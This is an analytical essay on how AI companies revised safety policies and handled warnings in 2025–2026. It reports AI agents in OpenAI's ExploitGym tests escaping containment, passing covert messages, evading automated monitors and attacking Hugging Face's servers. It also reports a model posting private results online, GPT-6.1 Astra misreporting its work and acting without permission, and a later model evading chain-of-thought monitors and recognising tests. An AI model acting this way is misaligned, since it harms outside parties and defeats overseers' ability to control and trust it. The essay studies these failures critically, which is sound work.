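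The change mattered most for a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On paper, the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to proceed. To rule out that a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic had to run tests that gave "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

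By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its models scored so highly on most of its tests of independent work that the results no longer showed how close the models were to the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The fullest account of the survey is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the survey questions and some unpublished evidence.

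The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was low.

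Five of the 16 participants initially chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that either they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or they had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found this not quite accurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. After the follow-up, the other 15 all put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%.

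METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey. Suppose two people misread the question and sound too worried, while two others misread it and sound too relaxed. If the company speaks only to the first two, the other two errors remain and the results look too reassuring. NASA's managers were similarly selective before the Challenger launch.

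The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, and its opening described it as one of the main inputs on whether the model needed that level. The key question came under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because it had found in its own experiments that software developers misjudge how much AI affects their work.

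METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. The evidence from public use did not exist in early February, so it supports the conclusion about risk but not the decision to release the model.

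Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, though it removed nothing. METR's criticisms therefore deserve more weight than its agreement, since a company with a veto is more likely to suppress bad news than good.

Wrongly ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold for Opus 4.6 would probably have done limited damage. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that crossed the threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already adopted, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, which covered much of what the written case would have had to address. In a statement the same day, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the threshold now required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

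Anthropic's openness about its weak evidence makes a knowing override less likely, because people who override a rule have little reason to draw attention to such weaknesses. But the company still changed what it accepted as proof without changing the rule's wording. The rule asked for strong evidence from tests, and Anthropic met it mainly with the opinions of 16 employees who knew what was at stake for the launch.

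In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thought that its system for deciding this had "broken down", though he considered every other company's system worse. His criticism of Anthropic's system matters more for future models than for Opus 4.6. If staff opinion is enough when the old tests stop working, Anthropic will depend on it most for its most capable models.

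METR also criticised the threshold itself. If AI systems ran every experiment while people only chose the direction of research, AI could progress dramatically faster without any model fully replacing a researcher. Anthropic could therefore apply its threshold correctly and still miss part of the danger the threshold was meant to detect.

### The end of the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, about three weeks after it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It had described the old one as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became capable enough to need ASL-3 security, the old policy required Anthropic to pause the training until that security was in place.

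Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is organised around a list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and regular Risk Reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, after questions from readers, the company added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, and the old policy was valuable because it specified when Anthropic had to pause.

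According to the news summary *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Earlier versions of the policy had tried to do both, and Anthropic said the capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. The Opus 4.6 survey supports this explanation, since the company had just found it very hard to decide whether a model had crossed one of the thresholds.

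Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to write clearer ones, or to set them lower so that doubtful cases fall on the safe side, but they don't explain why the duty to pause should depend on a competitor's position. That requires a separate argument about rivals, which Anthropic's policy had contained for some time. In a footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic said that if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, it might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the American government to regulate.

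The argument in the footnote can be correct for one company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose five companies each drop a safeguard, and each adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. Each could call its own share small, but together they would add five points. Anthropic could answer that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead, which might be worse. The strength of that answer depends on how much more careful Anthropic is, and a company is badly placed to judge this about itself.

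The publication Transformer's headline about the new policy, "The end of voluntary pauses", was premature, because both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later in the year. But the change did make it harder for an outsider to say that Anthropic should have paused and didn't.

Some later revisions made Anthropic's policy stricter. Version 3.2, from April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, so Anthropic no longer has sole control over who checks its work.

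### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, the month it released its models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which includes a clause similar to Anthropic's footnote. The framework normally calls for safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with a "High" or "Critical" capability. Under the clause, OpenAI could reduce its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

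OpenAI says the last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The condition limits how far standards can fall, but that limit depends on the least careful developer. If OpenAI's safeguards normally rated 10 on some scale and a rival's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet the condition. The requirement not to increase overall risk might rule out that drop, but OpenAI would decide whether it did.

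Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what the framework obliges OpenAI to do. They used affordance analysis, which grades how strongly something pushes people towards an action, from allowing it to demanding it. They concluded that the framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and demands no tests. The framework prioritises three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

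They also found that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he chooses, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can overrule or bypass the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board does not have to review his decisions. OpenAI could therefore release a model against the safety staff's advice and still comply with the framework.

Part of this critique goes too far. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework cannot demand anything, partly because it is "nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no written policy could bind anyone, however strict. They also rely on the 2024 membership of the board's safety committee, which is out of date. Their strongest evidence is the framework's wording, which gives one person the final say unless the board intervenes.

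In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Those practices are probably the easiest for the company to change, since only its own policy commits it to them.

### Disputes over wording and labels

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken this framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early 2026. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. Even if true, this is a weak defence, because OpenAI wrote the wording. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but AI companies tend to do the reverse with their own frameworks. Under Anthropic's old policy, for example, if the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement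 of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and then try to clarify the text in the next version.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, before it had published the model's safety report. A company may reasonably give a small group early access to find faults. But if the public can use a model, they face much the same risks whatever the company calls it, and the label mainly affects when outsiders can check the safety evidence.

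### Did the changes follow evidence or competition?

The table applies the test to each case.

| Case | Safety grounds the company gave | Nearby commercial event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests, March 2025 | Capabilities do not come in neat levels | Opus 4, seven weeks later | Unclear |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals, April 2025 | None that depends on new evidence | o3 and o4-mini, same month; the clause itself refers to rivals | Leans towards normalisation |
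| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Theft by insiders adds little risk | Opus 4, eight days later | Leans towards normalisation |
| Staff survey for Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Old tests no longer informative | The launch itself | Unclear |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Thresholds more ambiguous than expected | Opus 4.6, three weeks earlier; pauses now depend on rivals | Signs of both |
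| GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Disputed wording or a label | The launches themselves | Test does not apply |

Barkett and colleagues designed the test for revised rules, so it does not apply to the last row, where neither company rewrote a rule. The same problem arises with the Opus 4.6 survey, because Anthropic left its rule in place and changed the evidence it would accept. Someone comparing successive versions of the policy would not notice that change.

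Even for revisions, timing is weak evidence because AI companies launch models often. If a company releases a model every eight weeks and revises its policy on a random date, the revision has a 75% chance (six weeks out of eight) of falling within three weeks before or after a launch. The gap between Opus 4.6 and version 3.0 is therefore almost meaningless as evidence. The revision has a one-in-seven chance (8 days out of 56) of falling in the eight days before a launch, which makes the change to the security standard more suspicious, though a coincidence with those odds is not rare.

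Staff learn most about a new model when they test it for release, and they find out whether a safeguard is practical when they first have to use it. Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied ASL-3, so the company had an innocent reason to finish revising the standard the month the model launched. The timing of a rule change can show whether evidence or competition prompted it only if the two arise at different times, and before a launch they often arise together.

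An earlier revision can fit both explanations. Anthropic's first policy required a round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, disclosed the delay and said it had allowed better testing. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The late round was evidence that three months was too short. But the normalisation of deviance also usually begins this way, with a small departure from a standard that causes no visible harm and is followed by a looser standard.

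Barkett and colleagues also predict that normalisation would make procedures more permissive and clauses about competitors more entrenched, while learning would lead companies to qualify or strengthen their thresholds. The first prediction fits Anthropic's policy fairly well, since its footnote about rivals came before a version with an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", though an appendix can restrict a company as well as excuse it. The prediction about learning is hard to test because a company that qualifies a threshold may be making it either more accurate or easier to avoid.

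These cases are also a biased sample, because most are known for the objections they provoked. A fair test would code every revision, including those that nobody criticised. Anthropic's version 2.1, for example, dropped one promise but also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. There is now enough material to start such a test. Anthropic alone had published nine versions by July 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, and five of them appeared in less than five months.

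Dated drafts from inside the companies would be more useful than more counting. If Anthropic's security staff proposed the narrower standard early in 2025, after studying how thieves might steal the weights, the change probably came from what they learned and only happened to fall near a launch. The launch was probably the reason if someone first proposed the change in May, after finding that the company could not meet the old standard in time for Opus 4.

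## OpenAI's agent tests before the July 2026 break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and were looking for information that would help them score well. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission more than six weeks before the break-in, and others had investigated a related alert two weeks before it, but the tests continued both times.

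OpenAI ran ExploitGym to learn how dangerous its models were and which safeguards they needed before release. An internal research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage. The important decisions here were therefore about whether a test was safe enough to continue. These decisions are safety approvals too, but they are easy to overlook because a test that is already running continues unless somebody stops it.

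OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026, and most of the timeline below comes from it. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings, but it is still OpenAI's own account.

### The decisions to keep testing

| Date | What staff knew | What they did | Reason OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response | None |
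| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the network | Advised that the test need not stop | None |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service | Rebuilt the service, then restarted cyber tests | They had fixed the weaknesses they knew about |
| 19–20 July | Responders investigated another alert and linked it to the Hugging Face attack | Stopped ExploitGym | Evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible |

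OpenAI does not say which team saw the activity in May, whom that team told, or whether it had the power to stop anything. OpenAI executives described some of the agents' May behaviour at the Black Hat security conference in early August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), but outsiders could still believe that nobody at the company had seen it at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, wrote that the agents gained internet access on 26 May and "OpenAI did not notice". The technical report corrected this by disclosing that staff had seen the activity. This makes the company look worse, because failing to act on a warning is harder to excuse than missing it.

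The alert on 27 June came from a security tool that detected a port sweep, in which a program checks one machine after another for a way in. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a decision by the on-call staff. But if they advised, they must have been advising someone, and OpenAI does not say who that was or whether anyone more senior considered the question.

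There were plausible reasons for the on-call staff's advice. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so suspicious activity during the test is normal. Stopping the test would also have had a downside for safety, because OpenAI would have learned less about what its models could do. But when the staff gave their advice, they knew about more than the port sweep.

Suppose that one cyber test in 100 involves an escape, and that this alert goes off in every escape and in half of the other tests. The alert then raises the chance of an escape only from 1% to about 2%. Suppose also that agents use an unauthorised message board in every escape but in only 1% of other tests, whether or not the alert goes off. If responders then find agents using one, the chance rises to about 67%. On these invented numbers, it would be reasonable to let the test run after the alert but not after that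 discovery.

### The restart on 7 July

By late on 4 July the agents had overloaded the shared service, which they were supposed to use only for installing software, and it had stopped working. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised user account and scripts that let agents run their own commands. They took the service offline within hours, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the routes the agents had used. They reported the flaw to the company that makes the software on 6 July, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

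Restarting the tests is the closest thing to a formal sign-off in the sequence, because somebody must have allowed it. OpenAI does not name that person, but says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. An internal team had seen the board in late May, and the company's on-call staff had found it eight days before the investigation on 5 July.

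The leaders were therefore addressing only part of the problem. Repairing the server and fixing the flaw is the natural response to a hack, but the agents had also spent weeks sharing methods for getting around their restrictions, so somebody needed to ask whether they would find another way. They found one within about a day. They reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and set up a new message board that afternoon.

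According to the technical report, OpenAI had trained the model behind the new board while the first board was in use. Repairing the service could not remove anything the model had learned from that experience. The May sighting may therefore have been the most valuable of the three warnings, because pausing then could have changed the model's training as well as the test. Stopping one ExploitGym run on 27 June might have achieved little unless somebody had also asked why the agents were behaving this way.

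Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to a set of stolen Hugging Face passwords. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and made its involvement public on 21 July.

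Responders evidently had the means to stop a test, since they stopped one on 20 July and had taken a whole service offline on 5 July. It is less clear whether everyone who saw the earlier warnings had the authority to stop a test or knew whom to ask.

### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have". In the summary, OpenAI therefore accepts that staff made a mistake, not only that a different response was possible. It also acknowledges that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

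Critics have fairly complained that the technical report leaves out what OpenAI's employees were thinking. The report describes the agents' methods in detail, sometimes minute by minute, but quotes no message between employees about whether to stop. Readers cannot tell whether the on-call staff thought the message board was harmless, assumed another team was dealing with it, or worried about delaying the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report also omits the instructions researchers gave the agents.

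The independent investigation does not fill this gap. METR, which had also reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and spoke to OpenAI staff. But according to Forlini, OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period begins on the day the tests restarted, so it excludes the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the investigation of 5 July, which leaves the main management questions unanswered.

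The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding people. If they behaved the same way in May and June, people who looked for them would have had a good chance of finding them, as two groups of staff did.

OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded. State officials may obtain the missing records first. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and The Next Web reported that 15 states had told it to preserve documents. European law may help less because its duty to report serious incidents applies to powerful models only once they are on the market, and OpenAI never put the research model on the market.

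### The employees who warned about monitoring

On 29 September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the break-in to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the article, reprinted by DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

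The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so there is little doubt that the warning existed. The article is less clear about whether the reporters also saw the executives' reply or relied on the employees' description of it. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss the matter. The article does not name the executives who replied or give the date of the emails. The *Times* discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

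Two employees also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly. Employees told the *Times* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while Sam Altman was not closely involved. Their account does not show that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails.

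OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster" in improving security. As quoted, he neither confirmed nor denied that executives had cited release dates. If OpenAI had a good technical reason to reject the warning, it would have had a strong incentive to give it.

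OpenAI's own findings support the substance of the warning. The company already used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company has improved the software since the attack, so the version available in the spring might have done worse. Even so, the employees had apparently identified a real weakness before the attack.

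Better monitoring might not have been enough, because staff let the test continue after a monitoring tool alerted them on 27 June. An alert is useful only if the person who receives it understands it and is expected to act on it.

### Secrecy, schedule or a bad incident response

The sighting in May and the restart in July look most like structural secrecy. One team knew about the message board, the on-call staff rediscovered it, and the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it. Michael Teal was in a similar position when he approved Boeing's redesign of MCAS. However, the evidence that the leaders did not know comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in saying so. Even if they did not know about the board, they knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and testing resumed two days after responders discovered the takeover.

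An ordinary failure of incident response fits the 27 June decision better than structural secrecy, which cannot explain it because the people who gave the advice had the crucial information. 27 June was a Saturday, so there may have been fewer specialists to consult. OpenAI writes that agents' misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security responder might see a message board as an odd way of completing a hacking test, while an AI safety researcher would want to know why agents that were meant to work alone were cooperating. After the break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. This strongly suggests that the earlier rules were unclear.

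OpenAI was also slow to respond to some warnings that had nothing to do with a test or a launch. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the Objective-See Foundation, told the *Times* that his team reported a serious flaw in September, but that the right engineers saw the report only after he contacted people he knew at the company. When researchers from the security company Hacktron showed in July that they could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey at first called the lengths they had gone to "pretty sad". He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. If OpenAI handled warnings badly even when no test was at stake, a launch date may not explain its response in June.

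Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. The whole industry could have been unprepared for a new kind of failure, but every company could equally have been under the same competitive pressure, so these disclosures do little to show which explanation is right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier criticised OpenAI's safety board, told the *Times* that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, though he thought other companies were not much better.

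The emails are the main evidence for production pressure. Nothing published connects them to the advice of 27 June or the restart on 7 July, and the on-call staff may not have known about them. Also, the main attacker was a research model with no release date to meet, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, took part in the attack.

But pressure to launch could have affected the decision on 27 June without anyone mentioning a date that day. If executives had refused to spend time on better monitoring in the spring, the on-call staff in June would have had to judge the message board from a network alert, without any automatic report of what the agents were planning. An apparently ordinary mistake by a few people on a Saturday could partly be the result of a commercial decision made months earlier. The three explanations can therefore overlap.

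Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, blamed a "greedy company" in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) and compared the case to the Ford Pinto. The comparison goes further than the evidence, because a Ford memo put a price on expected deaths, whereas nothing reported so far shows that OpenAI's executives expected their agents to attack anyone. The company says it had tested and validated the test environment, so the executives may have believed it was secure. If so, extra monitoring would have seemed like a precaution against something that could not happen, much as the Nimrod's open hazards seemed like missing paperwork to people who assumed the aircraft was safe.

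The executives' reported reply is still unusual, because people who rationalise an approval normally give a technical reason for it and play down the date. If the *Times* is right, the executives gave the date itself as the reason and offered no evidence that the existing monitoring was good enough. This is closer to a knowing override than anything else in the record, but it would be one only if they also accepted that the employees were right about the monitoring.

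### David Robinson's resignation

A few days after the *Times* report, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned from OpenAI after more than three years. He had led transparency work on its safety team. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his main charge, that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than he thought necessary. Unlike the two employees who sent the emails, he criticised the company under his own name. But he was describing its general habits, so his essay is weak evidence about any particular decision in May, June or July.

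Robinson wrote that his colleagues were smart, worked hard and tried to make good choices, but he complained that OpenAI had succeeded "by trial and error" and still relied on it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection keep a single mistake from causing a disaster. He thought perhaps he should have stayed to argue for this, but that the company's pace made such a change almost impossible from inside.

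Trial and error can reasonably be defended on the grounds that nobody can predict every fault in a new technology, and that small failures can teach a company how to prevent large ones. But it works only if somebody acts on the small failures. By 5 July, before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had received three warnings, and it responded by repairing one service. That response counts against the company even by the standard of trial and error, which Robinson rejects.

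OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson's complaint was about pace, which only the last of these promises addresses. To keep that promise, OpenAI would sometimes have to give up a launch, as it had just done with GPT-6.1 Astra.

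## Releases and training runs held back in 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI was days or weeks from launching it. The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it had presented new models in the past.

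OpenAI was under heavy commercial pressure but stopped when it saw bad test results, whereas people under pressure in most of the earlier cases found reasons to go ahead. But nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, mainly from an interview that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave the *Journal*.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Jain said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

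The model had otherwise improved, becoming better at finishing long tasks without help and less "lazy" when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A model trained to get past obstacles may also try to get past a missing permission, so the fault may have been partly a side effect of the persistence customers wanted. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

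The press reports do not include the model's scores, the threshold or the name of the person who made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders make the final decision, so if OpenAI followed its usual procedure, the people responsible for its commercial plans also cancelled the launch.

Nobody has published an estimate of what the decision cost. OpenAI will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, so it did not lose the whole model. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than four weeks earlier. This made the refusal easier, much as the fallback plan would have done for GPT-4o. The company still gave up a new product on the eve of its conference, while Anthropic was competing for the same business customers.

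### What had changed by November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. There is evidence that OpenAI improved the model and added safeguards before releasing it, but too little to say whether it also lowered its standard for approval.

Jain had said that OpenAI would look for the root cause of the problems and train its models to behave better. The new model seems to behave differently. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intention is unclear. Developers can reduce this caution with instructions suggested in OpenAI's guide, which have the model make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working but still ask before doing anything destructive.

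According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misbehaviour and improved containment during training and tests. It had also planned to limit the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a smaller group of approved users.

According to the system card, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. This is similar to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

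The new model may still have been much more honest than the one OpenAI withheld. If GPT-6 Astra left out a known obstacle in 2% of its reports, for example, rates of 3% and 10% would both be worse, but a company could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second. The comparisons Mowshowitz quotes are all with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so they cannot show how much OpenAI had repaired. Comparing each model with the last one released is also a risky way to set a standard, because a series of small declines could each look acceptable, as seal erosion did to NASA's managers.

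GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. A model might misbehave in 10% of tasks when it thinks the work is real, and 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognised half its tests, testers would measure 6%. A later version that recognised three-quarters of them would score 4%, even if its behaviour in real work had not improved. Similar scores for the two Astra models are therefore weaker evidence of similar behaviour than they appear. Mowshowitz thinks the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

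OpenAI had expanded its monitoring, but in some tests the model it released was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works.

OpenAI determined, against its own commercial interest, that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" level for AI that improves AI. Astra was the first model it had released at that level. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting that the model had reached it.

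Commercial pressure had not eased by November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until the next year. Anthropic was about to list its own shares. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. But OpenAI had faced much the same competition in September, so pressure alone cannot explain why it approved one model and refused the other.

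### Training that stopped or started late

Companies also held back work on models that were not ready for release.

| When | What the company held back | Reason it gave | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use | The model had broken out onto the internet | Not reported |
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models meant for release | To improve security and monitoring after the July break-in | Two weeks |
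| September | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | A model in training had got around an internet block | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model | To meet higher safety and security standards | At least six weeks |

The first of these models had attracted attention in May for its mathematical ability. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI had told the model to keep some test results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI disclosed this a day before it admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face.

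The August pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The Bulgarian newspaper *Standart* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after this delay and restricted what the model could do in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that tests run after the July attack suggested its safeguards for released products would have prevented it. That is reassuring about the products, but the attack happened in a research environment.

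OpenAI responded to the next escape much faster than to the warnings in May and June. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network's address system to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

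OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding whether to stop, Control Room would have saved little time.

Anthropic's delay was different because the model did not exist yet. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would begin pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its systems. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

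Postponing a training run is usually easier than withholding a finished model, because the company has not yet paid for the computing or prepared a launch. The timing also made the delay easier for Amodei to announce, because Anthropic had already raised money from investors. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

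Besides postponing a training run, Anthropic had put off the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards and limited its own staff's use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. These decisions are closer to OpenAI's refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra than the postponed training run is, but Anthropic has given few details of them. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build more powerful ones, so that researchers have time to examine it.

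### Reviews before each stage

By November OpenAI had also changed how it approves models. It said in its post on managing risk that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The company said these requirements slow its releases.

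Reviewing a model earlier should make it easier to withhold approval. A team that finds a fault during training can change the training instead of having to disappoint customers just before launch. Earlier reviews also partly address the complaint that AI companies write safety cases only after finishing the product.

But a review before each stage would not necessarily have prevented the July break-in, because the agents were still in the research stage and no review would have been due. OpenAI is relying on other measures to make research safer. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and tests the system by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

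The new steps do not clearly change who has the final say. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group could already request more tests or stronger protections, but not require them. In November OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. It did not say which decisions must go to either body.

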